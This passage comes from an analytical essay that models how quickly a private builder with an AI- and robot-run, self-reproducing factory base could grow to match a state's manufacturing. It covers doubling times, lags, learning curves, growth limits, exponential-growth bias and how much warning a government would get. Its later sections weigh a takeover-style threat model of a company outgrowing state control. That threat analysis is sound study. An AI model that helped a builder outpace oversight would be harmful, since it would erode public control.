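Smaller gains in speed also help. In Binder's model, leaving out offices and canteens raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year, which would shorten the climb from 12.6 years to 9.8 for a builder with $1 billion. To save as much time with money alone, the builder would need a seed of about $7 billion.

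The same comparison shows that uncertainty about the doubling time matters more than uncertainty about the size of the seed. At one doubling a year, starting with $1 billion instead of $100 billion adds 6.6 years to the climb. But a builder who starts with $1 billion needs about four years if the base doubles every four months, and about 25 years if it doubles every two years.

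## What if the doubling time changes along the way?

The totals so far are based on a constant doubling time. A real industrial base would probably grow slowly at first, because it would have too few of the machines that make other machines. Growth might then speed up as its owner found cheaper ways to produce, and slow down again as ore, land or customers ran short.

### The slow start

Binder simulated how long the American economy would take to move from its present mix of industries to the mix that grows fastest. His model divides the economy into 71 industries and assumes that robots and AI can do all the work from the first day. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's plant to run and where to install new capital. Consumption and foreign trade stay at their present levels, so all additional output can go into growth.

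The planner should first expand machinery, metals and construction, almost regardless of the final goal. Once the industries are in the right proportions, the whole economy grows at its maximum rate, and the planner switches to the desired product only near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long trip does best to take the motorway even if it is a detour. A builder who copies factories first and makes weapons later follows the same rule.

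Binder measures progress by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because every industry needs energy and this is the slowest essential industry to expand.

| Utilities output compared with today | Years, with plants running their present hours | Years, with plants running around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Twice | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Four times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Eight times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

In the faster case, the three doublings take 2.4, 1.4 and 1.1 years, or 4.9 years in total. At the maximum growth rate in this version of the model, 0.71 a year, they would take 2.9 years. Starting with the wrong mix of industries therefore adds about two years, or almost four at present running hours. This delay occurs only once, so it matters less over many doublings than over a few.

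Machinery and metals output doubles within months, since the United States makes little of either compared with what fast growth requires. Electricity output doubles slowly because the industry is large and power stations need a lot of capital. Tearing down shops and offices for their materials would save a few months at most. Much of the existing capital is housing, which is of little use for building factories, and people still need most of the rest.

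These times assume that new plants start producing at once. If capital takes about four to six months on average to become productive, and people save half of the economy's output, the first doubling takes 3.7 to 4.3 years. If they save only 30 percent, it takes 4.7 to 5.3 years. Saving more than about 70 percent brings no further gain, because the economy cannot build machines any faster.

Four to five years is fast but not outlandish. China's electricity output grew by about 14 percent a year in the mid-2000s, which doubles it in a little over five years. But Binder's planner makes no mistakes and has working construction robots from the start, so a real transition could easily take longer. It could also be quicker if the country had already automated many factories by the time AI could do all the work.

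### Would a private seed avoid this delay?

A private builder does not have to supply a whole population with food, homes and medical care, and it can choose the right mix of machines from the beginning. American machinery makers produce roughly $400 billion of goods a year, so if half of a $10 billion seed were machinery, the builder would need little more than 1 percent of a year's output. A $100 billion seed would need more than a tenth, and the builder would probably have to wait for some of the machinery.

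The wait would be longer if many companies were buying at the same time. Binder expects investors to bid against each other for machinery and construction workers once AI can run factories, which would raise the prices of physical goods at first. If prices doubled, the builder's money would buy half as much equipment, and reaching the size of a major state's industry would take one more doubling.

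Buying existing companies would be quicker than ordering new machines, but the companies might have the wrong mix of machines. Suppose a builder buys the badly balanced version of the two-industry economy from the section on doubling time, which has $180 of machines in energy, only $20 in machine building, and no growth. The right mix would be $100 in each.

The best response is to stop replacing the energy plant, which is far too large, and put every new machine into machine building. Machine building then grows at 0.90 a year while the energy plant shrinks at 0.10, and the two are equal after 2.2 years. By then the base is worth $289, compared with $482 if it had started with the right mix. After that it grows at the same rate as a base that started with the right mix, but stays 15 months behind.

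A technology company that owns data centres and robot assembly plants might face a longer delay because it has no power stations or mines. It can buy electricity and metal while it is small, but it would have to start building its own energy industry years before it needed one.

A small seed with well-chosen machines could therefore avoid most of the two-year delay. A builder who tried to spend $100 billion quickly, or bought whatever companies were for sale, might lose a year or two, much as the country would.

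### Construction lags

A builder has to commit steel, concrete and machines to a factory long before it produces anything. Suppose the base would grow at a rate a if new capital went to work at once, but every plant instead starts some fixed time after the builder commits the materials. The capital that starts work today then comes from the output of an earlier and smaller base. This gives

> g = a × e^(−g × lag)

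The growth rate g appears on both sides because slower growth also means that the earlier base was closer in size to the later one. One can solve the equation by guessing g, calculating the right-hand side, and using the result as the next guess.

With Binder's rate of 0.79 for a and a lag of half a year, a first guess of 0.79 for the growth rate gives 0.53, the next round gives 0.61, and the rate settles at 0.59. At that rate, the base was 74 percent of its present size half a year ago, and 74 percent of 0.79 is about 0.59. The doubling time rises from about 10.5 months to about 14. The full 400-industry model in *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives almost the same growth rate, 0.58, when both buildings and equipment take half a year to become productive.

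The lag in the formula is shorter than the construction time because builders commit materials gradually. In a plant that takes six months to build, the average piece of steel is committed only three months before the plant is finished. Most factories take one to two years to build and the quickest large ones about six months, so the lag for buildings is between three months and a year. For that range, with equipment lags of one to three months, Binder's table gives growth rates of about 0.57 to 0.70 a year, which means the base doubles every 12 to 15 months.

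Like a one-off delay, a construction lag costs a fast-growing base the most.

| Doubling time without a lag | Doubling time with a half-year lag | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5.3 years | 7 percent |
| 12 months | 15.7 months | 30 percent |
| 6 months | 9.4 months | 56 percent |
| 1 month | 3.4 months | 240 percent |

A base that would double every month without the lag grows more slowly with it. Even at that slower rate, the capital that starts work today comes from a time when the base was less than a third of its present size.

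This is a serious problem for Davidson's scenario in which a company doubles its capital nine times in nine months. With a half-year lag, the nine doublings would take 31 months. Machines that made twice as much for the same capital would reduce the doubling time only from 3.4 months to 2.6. To double its capital every month, a company would have to build factories in weeks.

### Speeding up through learning

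Producers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. If robots and factories become cheaper to make, a base of a given size can build more of them each year. In the invented example from the first section, making twice as many machines with the same capital would raise the growth rate from 0.42 to 0.92. The rate would slightly more than double because wear would stay the same.

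Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. The total time needed to match a major state's industry depends greatly on which number in this range is right. Suppose it takes nine doublings, roughly the gap between $10 billion and American manufacturing, and the first lasts a year.

If the growth rate doubles after every doubling of the factory base, the nine doublings take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256, which add up to almost exactly 2 years. If the rate doubles after every three doublings, the total is 3 × 1 + 3 × 1/2 + 3 × 1/4 = 5.25 years. If it doubles after every five, the total is 5 × 1 + 4 × 1/2 = 7 years.

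| Doublings needed | No learning | Growth rate doubles after every five | After every three | After every one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 years | 5.5 years | 4.5 years | 2.0 years |
| 9 | 9 years | 7.0 years | 5.25 years | 2.0 years |
| 12 | 12 years | 8.0 years | 5.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 15 | 15 years | 8.75 years | 5.8 years | 2.0 years |

The size of the starting factory base hardly matters in the last two columns, because the later doublings are so short. In the fastest case, the ninth doubling would take about a day and a half, which is not long enough for concrete to set. Even an infinite number of doublings would take only six years in the "three" column and two in the "one" column. That is impossible, so the growth rate has to stop rising at some point.

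Forethought uses animal populations to estimate a rough limit on how fast the industrial base could double. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. If no doubling could be shorter than six weeks, the fastest climb would take 2.5 years instead of 2. The limit makes little difference because the first three doublings already take 1.75 years.

Construction lags have a larger effect. If every plant needs half a year before it starts to produce, nine doublings take roughly 3.8 years when the growth rate would otherwise double after each one. They take 7.8 years when it would double after every three and 9.6 when it would double after every five. (These figures assume that the lag stays the same throughout, although builders would probably learn to construct factories faster too.)

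### How good is the evidence for learning?

Forethought's range comes from experience curves, which relate the cost of a product to the total amount of it ever made. Most of the figures are from a 2013 paper by Nagy and colleagues, but those for farming, Moore's law and the whole economy are from Bloom and colleagues (2020).

| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
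| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 |
| Farming | 2 to 10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots | 1 |

The robot figure is the most directly relevant and the least reliable. It comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which did not publish its data, and Forethought says it has no trustworthy figures for robots. The range of one to five also leaves out the slowest cases, in chemicals, energy and farming. An industrial base needs a lot of chemicals and energy, and if its costs halved only after ten doublings, a builder nine doublings short of parity would get there before its growth rate had doubled once.

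Cheaper robots alone would not double the growth rate anyway. Buildings, power stations and heavy machines would have to become much cheaper too.

A small private builder has a further disadvantage with old technologies. Experience curves are based on everything that anyone has made, and the world has been making steel and machine tools for well over a century. A company with a thousandth of American industry could double its steel output several times and add almost nothing to the world's experience. But the world has made very few humanoid robots and has little experience with factories designed to run without people, so a builder might improve quickly at both.

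Experience curves also do not prove that production lowers costs. As output grew over the decades, scientists made discoveries and engineers tested new designs, and some of that work would have happened even if output had not grown. If progress depends partly on time, costs at a base that doubles every year will fall less with each doubling than they did in past industries.

Smarter engineers could have the opposite effect. One reader of Forethought's article on LessWrong suggested that the curve should depend on intelligence, because the historical figures describe how quickly people learn. Binder also expects technology to change within a few doublings, by which time AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones. But even the best engineers have to wait for physical tests, such as heating a furnace or running a bearing until it wears out.

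The slow end of Forethought's range is more plausible than the fast end for a small private base, at least until someone shows that steelworks and power stations can get cheaper as quickly as electronics have.

### When growth runs into limits

No exponential can continue forever on a planet of fixed size. A growing base may use up the best ores, the cheapest oil, the available sites or its customers' demand. Its growth then slows until the curve looks like a stretched letter S. A standard formula for this, the logistic equation, multiplies the original growth rate by the share of the room for growth that is still left:

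> growth rate = a × (1 − size / ceiling)

Suppose a builder starts with $10 billion, initially doubles once a year, and can grow to at most $10.8 trillion, twice the capital of American manufacturing. Growth is almost exponential while the base is small. The last three doublings before it matches American manufacturing take about 13, 15 and 19 months, so reaching that point takes ten years instead of nine.

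For a small seed, the additional time depends almost entirely on how close the target is to the ceiling:

> extra doublings = log₂(1 / (1 − target / ceiling))

A ceiling on growth matters only if it is close to the size of the state's industry, or below it. A ceiling ten times that size delays the builder by the equivalent of 0.15 doublings, or about two months. If the ceiling is only 10 percent above the size of the state's industry, the delay is 3.5 doublings, and if it is below, the builder never reaches parity.

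Minerals probably do not set such a low limit. Binder points out that mining is only about 1 percent of American output, so it could become much more expensive without slowing growth very much. *The AI Industrial Explosion* tests this by raising the amount of equipment that mines and wells need for the same output. The growth rates it gives correspond to these doubling times:

| Equipment needed for the same output | Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | Oil and gas | All mining, oil and gas |
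|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 11 months | 11 months | 11 months |
| Twice as much | 11 months | 11 months | 12 months |
| 5 times | 11 months | 14 months | 17 months |
| 10 times | 11 months | 20 months | 26 months |
| 20 times | 11 months | 36 months | 50 months |

Copper has the most serious shortage of any metal that industry uses in bulk. Its ore was about 2 percent copper in 1900 and is 0.5 percent today, so mines now process four times as much rock for each tonne of copper. Even so, Binder estimates that copper mines would need only twice as much equipment per tonne if the economy were five times its present size, and 3.3 times as much if it were ten times as large. Iron mines, whose product a fast-growing economy needs in far larger amounts, would need only 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne at ten times the present size. Aluminium could also replace copper in most wiring.

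Oil is the exception, because people have already extracted about half of what present methods can recover, leaving some 1,500 billion barrels. Binder estimates that doubling the world's capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and that too little remains for a fivefold increase. Gas would last much longer and coal longer still, but burning them on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate.

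A builder who only wants to match American manufacturing would stop well short of these limits. The United States accounts for roughly a sixth of the world's manufacturing, so matching it would add about a sixth to the current total. The time needed to open new mines is a more likely problem, since a large mine often takes more than a decade to plan and build. There would still be enough ore in the ground, and the delay would matter only once the builder could no longer buy enough metal from others.

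A climate law could slow the builder more than geology would. If the law forced it to switch from fossil fuels to solar power and batteries for the last three of its twelve doublings, each of those three would take about 18 months instead of 11 at Binder's rates. That would add nearly two years.

Customers matter if the builder has to sell goods to pay for materials or keep public support. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A company the size of American manufacturing could therefore find enough buyers, provided they could afford its products. Suitable sites may run out sooner, because a factory needs a power supply, transport links and official permission as well as empty land. A government could stop the growth at any point by refusing to issue more permits.

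### Which assumption matters most?

The following totals are all for the same climb of nine doublings, starting at one year each. Every row changes one thing.

| Change | Length of the climb |
|---|---|
| None | 9 years |
| Growth levels off at twice the target | 10 years |
| The seed loses two years to the wrong mix of industries | 11 years |
| New plants take half a year to become productive | 11.7 years |
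| Growth rate doubles after every five doublings | 7 years |
| Growth rate doubles after every three | 5.25 years |
| Growth rate doubles after every one | 2 years |

Learning has the largest effect. It could shorten the total time by two to seven years, while each of the delays adds one to three. The assumption about learning also has the weakest evidence.

If learning is slow, the half-year lag roughly cancels its effect, and the doublings take 9.6 years in total, close to the simple estimate of nine. If the growth rate would otherwise double after each doubling, they take less than four years in total, even with the lag.

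## Why does the buildup stay small until near the end?

One doubling before parity, the builder's base is half the size of the target, because the last doubling has to take it from half to the whole. Two doublings before parity it is a quarter of the target, three before it is an eighth, and seven before it is 1/128, or 0.8 percent. With k doublings still to go,

> share of the target = 1 / 2^k

This formula doesn't depend on the size of the seed or the doubling time. Builders who start with $1 billion and $100 billion are both at 12.5 percent of their target when they have three doublings left, whether those take three years or three months. A larger seed only removes doublings from the start of the buildup.

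The last doubling adds as much as the starting base and all the earlier doublings together. If a base grows from 1 to 512 in nine doublings, the first eight bring it to 256 and the ninth adds another 256.

Halfway through the buildup, half of the doublings remain, so the base is still far below half the target. It has reached only 4.4 percent of the target if the buildup takes nine doublings, and 1.6 percent if it takes twelve.

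| Doublings in the whole climb | Share of the target halfway through | Part of the climb spent below 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12.5 percent | 45 percent |
| 9 | 4.4 percent | 63 percent |
| 12 | 1.6 percent | 72 percent |
| 15 | 0.6 percent | 78 percent |

Growing from 10 percent of the target to parity always takes 3.3 doublings. A longer climb therefore means a longer time at a small size, and the final stretch stays the same. (If growth speeds up along the way, the final stretch is shorter still.)

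### A climb from $10 billion

The next table shows a builder who starts with $10 billion, doubles it every year and aims to match the $5.4 trillion of capital in American manufacturing.

| Year | Base at the end of the year | Added during the year | Share of the target | Target divided by base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10 billion | – | 0.2 percent | 540 |
| 1 | $20 billion | $10 billion | 0.4 percent | 270 |
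| 2 | $40 billion | $20 billion | 0.7 percent | 135 |
| 3 | $80 billion | $40 billion | 1.5 percent | 68 |
| 4 | $160 billion | $80 billion | 3.0 percent | 34 |
| 5 | $320 billion | $160 billion | 5.9 percent | 17 |
| 6 | $640 billion | $320 billion | 12 percent | 8.4 |
| 7 | $1,280 billion | $640 billion | 24 percent | 4.2 |
| 8 | $2,560 billion | $1,280 billion | 47 percent | 2.1 |
| 9 | $5,120 billion | $2,560 billion | 95 percent | 1.05 |

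The builder reaches parity with American manufacturing about four weeks into the tenth year. After five years, more than half of the total time, it has 6 percent of what it needs. In the ninth year alone, it adds the equivalent of almost half of American manufacturing.

On an ordinary chart 20 centimetres high, with $5.4 trillion at the top, the seed is less than half a millimetre above the bottom, about the thickness of a pen line. The curve is 3 millimetres high after three years and 12 millimetres high after five. It then seems to bend sharply upward, and it rises from 9.5 centimetres to 19 in the ninth year.

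The bend comes from the scale of the chart, and nothing about the factories changes when the curve reaches it. A chart of only the first five years, with $320 billion at the top, would show a curve with exactly the same shape as the last five years on the full chart, including an apparent bend near the end.

A logarithmic chart avoids this effect because equal distances on its vertical axis stand for equal ratios. The step from $10 billion to $20 billion is as tall as the step from $2.56 trillion to $5.12 trillion, about 2.2 centimetres on the same sheet of paper. The whole buildup appears as a straight line, and the early years are as easy to see as the late ones.

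### How people misjudge exponential growth

Even people who have the right figures often misread them. Since the 1970s, psychologists have asked people to continue series that grow exponentially, and most of the answers are far too low. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) calls this "exponential growth bias" and defines it as a tendency to treat exponential growth as linear.

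Wagenaar and Sagaria published the best-known experiment in 1975. In a typical task of this kind, people see an index's values for five successive years, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and predict its value five years later without calculating. The correct answer here is about 22,000. Timmers and Wagenaar report in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that most people in the 1975 experiment took account of only about a fifth of the growth rate when they saw numbers, and about 4 percent of it when they saw a graph.

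Someone who used a fifth of the actual growth rate and made no other adjustment would predict about 400 instead of 22,000. They would also expect a factory base that actually doubles every year to double only every five years. Many participants raised their answers somewhat, but the amount had little to do with the growth they saw.

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed", although other researchers cite it more and more. Its exact fractions therefore deserve little weight. But later experiments with different designs also found large underestimates, so the general finding does not depend on those fractions.

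A 1983 national survey of American households provides evidence from outside the laboratory. Respondents estimated the total cost of buying $1,000 worth of furniture in twelve monthly instalments, then the interest rate those payments implied. If the total is $1,200, the yearly rate is about 35 percent, rather than the apparent 20 percent, because the buyer pays off part of the debt every month. In *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, an earlier working paper, Stango and Zinman found that when the payments implied a rate of 50 percent, the typical answer was about 30 percentage points too low. More than 99 percent of all errors were underestimates.

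About a quarter of the respondents gave the simple rate, which lenders often advertised at the time, so they may have understood "interest rate" differently. Among the rest, more than twelve times as many people gave an answer below the simple rate as above it. Stango and Zinman (2009) report that households with a larger bias borrowed more and saved less. An official who tried to judge a company's growth rate from its yearly spending would face a similar problem, because that also requires inferring a rate from amounts of money.

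In *Exponential‐Growth Bias And Lifecycle Consumption*, Levy and Tasoff found that about a third of a representative American sample ignored compounding completely, and that showing people a simple graph did not reduce the bias.

### What the pandemic experiments add

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested ways to explain exponential growth on 459 students at Swiss universities in March 2020. The students read about a country with 974 cases of a disease and had to answer by intuition, without a calculator. Some read that cases grew by 26 percent a day and others that cases doubled every three days, which is nearly the same rate. In 30 days, cases would double ten times and reach about a million. That is close to the growth needed to get from $10 billion to the size of American manufacturing.

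| Question | Correct answer | Median answer with a daily growth rate | Median answer with a doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many cases will there be in 30 days? | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| How long until there are a million cases? | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |

A guess of 15,000 allows for only four of the ten doublings, and one of 256,000 allows for eight. But among students who had to estimate a time, the median answer was exactly right.

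Arithmetic could explain part of this improvement, since even a large error in size corresponds to a modest error in time. But it cannot explain all of it, because cases growing only fast enough to reach 15,000 in 30 days would take about 76 days to reach a million, and the median student said 30. Many individual answers were still wrong, and 42 percent of the students who saw the daily growth rate overestimated how long cases would take to reach a million.

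The students also underestimated the benefit of slowing the disease down. Measures that cut daily growth from 26 to 9 percent would prevent about 986,000 cases in 30 days, but the median guess was 8,600. When students were asked how many days the measures would gain the country, the median guess was 60, much closer to the right answer of 50. Officials considering a tax or other measure to slow a builder might make the same mistake if they ask how much smaller its base would be in ten years. They would probably judge better if they asked how many years the measure would gain them.

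*Intuition and exponential growth* reports the same answers and notes that the error was more common when the disease spread faster. Among students given daily growth rates, 65 percent underestimated the slow outbreak and 90 percent underestimated the fast one. If the same is true of factories, people will misjudge a base most often when it is growing fast and they have the least time to correct the mistake.

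People also misjudged growth that had already happened. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans in late March 2020 how many cases there had been in their country on each of the previous five days. The guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they understated the growth by 46 percent. Conservatives made larger errors than liberals, which suggests political loyalties can affect how people read such figures.

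In a second study, a three-sentence warning about this mistake only partly reduced it. In a third, all participants learned that cases doubled every three days and predicted the number 15 days later. Those who wrote down an estimate for every third day gave final answers 173 percent higher than those who guessed the total at once.

Wagenaar and Timmers reported in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* that working in steps had not helped in the older research. The results may differ because the steps in the pandemic study were exactly one doubling long, so people only had to multiply by two.

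### Which presentation works best?

More frequent reports can make forecasts worse. In 1978 Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students the same growth curve, presented as three, five or seven numbers. Students who saw three numbers made predictions about three times as high as those who saw seven, and were closer to the truth. With more numbers, the jumps between them are smaller, which seems to make people less willing to predict a large figure. Monthly bulletins on a growing industrial base could therefore be less alarming than one report every two years.

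People judge exponential growth better when the series is inverted so that the numbers shrink. In 1977 Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students shrinking series, and the median student took account of more than half of the growth rate, compared with a fifth for growing series. The best quarter of the students got it about right. The last column of the year-by-year table therefore shows how many times larger American manufacturing is than the company. An official may find it easier to see where the series is heading from 540, 270 and 135 times than from 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 percent.

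A chart can hide growth when its axis is scaled to fit something much larger. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. People underestimated most when the chart was linear and its axis ran to 10,000 cases, as it might to include a country with a more advanced epidemic. Logarithmic charts produced much better estimates. A linear chart that shows a young industrial base beside a whole state's industry hides early growth in the same way.

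Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, also found smaller errors with logarithmic charts among 521 people. But Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, found that people who saw Covid-19 deaths on a logarithmic chart understood the past less well and made worse predictions. *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment* reports that such charts also made people less worried, and that education reduced this effect but did not remove it.

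The volunteers in the study by Hutzler and colleagues had logarithmic scales explained to them beforehand, which may account for some of the disagreement. For a general audience, a sentence giving the doubling time and the years left is probably safer than either kind of chart.

A government would have analysts to calculate all this instead of relying on intuition. But someone has to order the calculation, and people tend not to notice that they need one. Levy and Tasoff (2017), in *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*, found that people overestimate their ability to answer questions about exponential growth, even with a spreadsheet.

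The experiments also don't help an official judge whether a particular company will keep growing, which is the hardest part of a real forecast. They show that people underestimate growth they know will continue. Wagenaar and Timmers told their students to assume that nothing would interrupt the growth, but nobody can promise that about a company. Most fast growth does end, so an official who predicts that a fast-growing manufacturer will soon slow down may be making a reasonable allowance.

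### How much warning would there be?

If a state takes the builder seriously once its base reaches a certain share of the target, the time left until parity is

> warning time = log₂(1 / share) × doubling time

| Share of the target when the state takes notice | Doublings left | Two years each | One year each | Six months each | One month each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 6.6 | 13 years | 6.6 years | 3.3 years | 6.6 months |
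| 5 percent | 4.3 | 8.6 years | 4.3 years | 2.2 years | 4.3 months |
| 10 percent | 3.3 | 6.6 years | 3.3 years | 20 months | 3.3 months |
| 25 percent | 2.0 | 4 years | 2 years | 12 months | 2 months |
| 50 percent | 1.0 | 2 years | 12 months | 6 months | 1 month |

These times assume that the state does not grow and that the builder needs full parity.

How much warning a state needs depends on what it has to do. Ordinary legal action against a large company is slow. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the court ordered remedies in September 2025. During such a case, a base that doubled every year would grow from 1 percent of the target to 30 percent. Emergency action can be much faster. President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the American steel industry overnight in April 1952, but the Supreme Court ruled less than two months later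 that he had no authority to do it.

Suppose a state needs five years to respond effectively. If the base doubles every two years, the state has to start responding by the time the base reaches 18 percent of the target. If it doubles every year, the state has to start at 3 percent. If it doubles every six months, a builder with $10 billion reaches the target in four and a half years, so the state would have to start before the initial base begins operating.

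A state can detect the buildup earlier by watching machinery and metals, where the builder's capital is concentrated. American companies hold only about $885 billion of capital in these industries. If half of the builder's base were in them, that half would equal 18 percent of the American companies' capital there after five years, when the builder's share of all manufacturing is still 6 percent. An alarm set at 10 percent would go off about 19 months earlier if it measured these industries instead of manufacturing as a whole.

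### Is the long weak phase reassuring?

A sceptic can take comfort from how long the builder stays small. Starting from $10 billion, it spends almost six of the nine years with less than a tenth of the target's capacity. During that time it depends on the state for permits, on utilities for power and on courts to protect its property, and it could not outproduce the state. Each year gives the government another chance to inspect it, tax it or break it up. Being almost finished also gains the builder little, because one doubling short of parity it still has only half the state's capacity.

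For someone worried about such a takeover, the same curve means that a government may see no reason to act until little time is left. If officials wait until the builder has a tenth of the nation's manufacturing capital, they have 3.3 years before it reaches the target at one doubling a year, less than a presidential term. Officials would also have to act against a company that had added less than 6 percent of the target in five years and was about to add another 18 percent in the next two. Breaking up a successful manufacturer with 1 percent of the country's industrial capital looks excessive, and by the time the government has a much better reason to act, suppliers, customers and investors all over the country depend on the company.

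Both descriptions are accurate, and the doubling time largely determines which matters more. At one or two years per doubling, a government that begins to act at 1 percent has between 6 and 13 years, which is enough for legislation and long court cases. At one month per doubling, it has less than seven months, and even emergency measures might come too late. Since the best estimates for present technology are around a year, the sceptic has the stronger case, as long as officials respond to the growth rate and don't wait for the base to become large.

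The buildup would be visible enough to respond to from the first day. A $10 billion plant is only 0.2 percent of American manufacturing capital, but it is one of the largest industrial projects in the country, on the scale of Toyota's battery factory. It would need building permits, a large power connection and thousands of deliveries, and local politicians usually want to attend the opening of such a plant. After three years the builder would have the equivalent of eight such plants, and after six years 64.

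Early growth alone is not enough to identify a self-reproducing factory base. A company that raises money from investors can also double its factories for a few years, and from the outside its first doublings look much the same. But a self-reproducing base makes most of its own new machines, robots and power equipment, and an inspector could check this while the base was still below 1 percent of the target.

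## Has any company or country kept doubling for that long?

A private builder needs roughly six to sixteen doublings to match a state's industry, and in the models each doubling takes about a year. Production records contain several runs of six to eleven doublings, some faster than one a year, but all are for single products, such as tanks or cars. Whole industrial economies have grown much more slowly, and even the fastest took several years to double.

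### Wartime surges

Denain and Rivière collected cases in which a war suddenly forced up the output of some product. For each case they give the factor by which yearly output grew before the shock and after it. A yearly factor m converts into a doubling time as follows:

> doubling time in months = 12 × 0.693 / ln(m)

American fighter production, for example, grew 2.8-fold a year. The natural logarithm of 2.8 is 1.03, so output doubled about every eight months.

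| Product | Yearly factor before | Yearly factor during the surge | Doubling time during the surge | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, 1941–44 | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 5.4 months | 6.5 |
| US tanks, 1940–43 | 2.57 | 4.47 | 5.5 months | 6.5 |
| US fighter planes, 1940–44 | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months | 5 |
| Soviet tanks, 1941–43 | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months | 1.9 |
| US and EU artillery shells since 2022 | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months | 2.3 |
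| First-person-view drones since 2022 | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months | 1.2 |

For the four Second World War cases, the doublings in the last column come from historical production totals. For shells and drones, they come from assuming three years of growth at the rate shown.

Synthetic rubber and American tanks had the longest runs, at six and a half doublings. That would be enough for a builder who started with $100 billion, who would need 5.8 doublings to match American manufacturing. After the same run, a builder who started with $1 billion would have only about a sixtieth of what it needed.

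Growth in tank production slowed more quickly than the averages suggest. American factories made about 330 tanks in 1940, 4,050 in 1941, 25,000 in 1942 and 29,500 in 1943. Output grew twelvefold, then sixfold, then by only 18 percent, and in 1944 it fell to about 17,500. The Army wanted fewer tanks by then, so the fall doesn't show that the factories had reached a physical limit. Soviet tank production nearly quadrupled in 1942 but hardly changed in 1943.

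The drone figure of 32 percent growth a year is probably too low for first-person-view drones, the weapons it is meant to describe. A pilot steers these drones through an onboard camera, and small workshops in Ukraine built most of the early ones. Denain and Rivière report that output has since passed 2 million a year. If the workshops started at 20,000 a year, output has grown a hundredfold, which would take almost 17 years at 32 percent a year. The figure may actually cover drones of every kind.

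### Robot production in 2025 and 2026

Output of the newest types of robot is growing about as fast as wartime weapons production did, even without a war to drive it. The next table gives Denain and Rivière's estimates.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
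| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |

Humanoid robot shipments kept up this pace in the first half of 2026. They passed 22,000, nearly 300 percent more than a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). That is almost a fourfold increase, or almost two doublings in a year. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), which uses Counterpoint's data, reports more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter. That brings the nine-month total to over 38,000. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, and the doubling time will have lengthened slightly to seven months.

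Other counts of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one estimate of 19,100 for the whole world and another of more than 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports an industry committee's count of more than 40,000 for China. The highest count is about twice the lowest, a difference of one doubling, or about half a year of growth at the present rate.

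Only 13 percent of the humanoids in Counterpoint Research's count, about 2,900 machines, went to manufacturing, while more than 60 percent went to entertainment, research or the collection of training data. The firm had forecast in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72 percent of new humanoids in 2027. Demand from theme parks and laboratories could run out long before twelve doublings, which is why Denain and Rivière consider the six-month figure a poor guide to the future.

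Factories have used robotic arms for decades, and the market is mature. IFR reports that factories installed 11 percent more industrial robots in 2025 than in 2024, a rate that would double installations in 6.6 years. It expects slower growth from now on, from just over 600,000 installations in 2025 to 806,000 in 2029, which means a doubling time of more than nine years. China's installations rose by 20 percent in 2025, fast enough to double in under four years, while Japan's fell by 19 percent.

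All these rates could rise if robots became able to do most manual work. Denain and Rivière find that in the most comparable wartime cases, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. They imagine demand surging from the end of 2027, when factories are making humanoids at a rate of 200,000 a year, and consider 5 to 10 million a year plausible by the end of 2030. That is about five doublings in three years, or one every six to eight months. The starting rate of 200,000 looks realistic, since shipments in the third quarter of 2026 correspond to 64,000 a year and need to double only 1.6 more times in about 16 months to reach it.

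### Tesla's nine doublings

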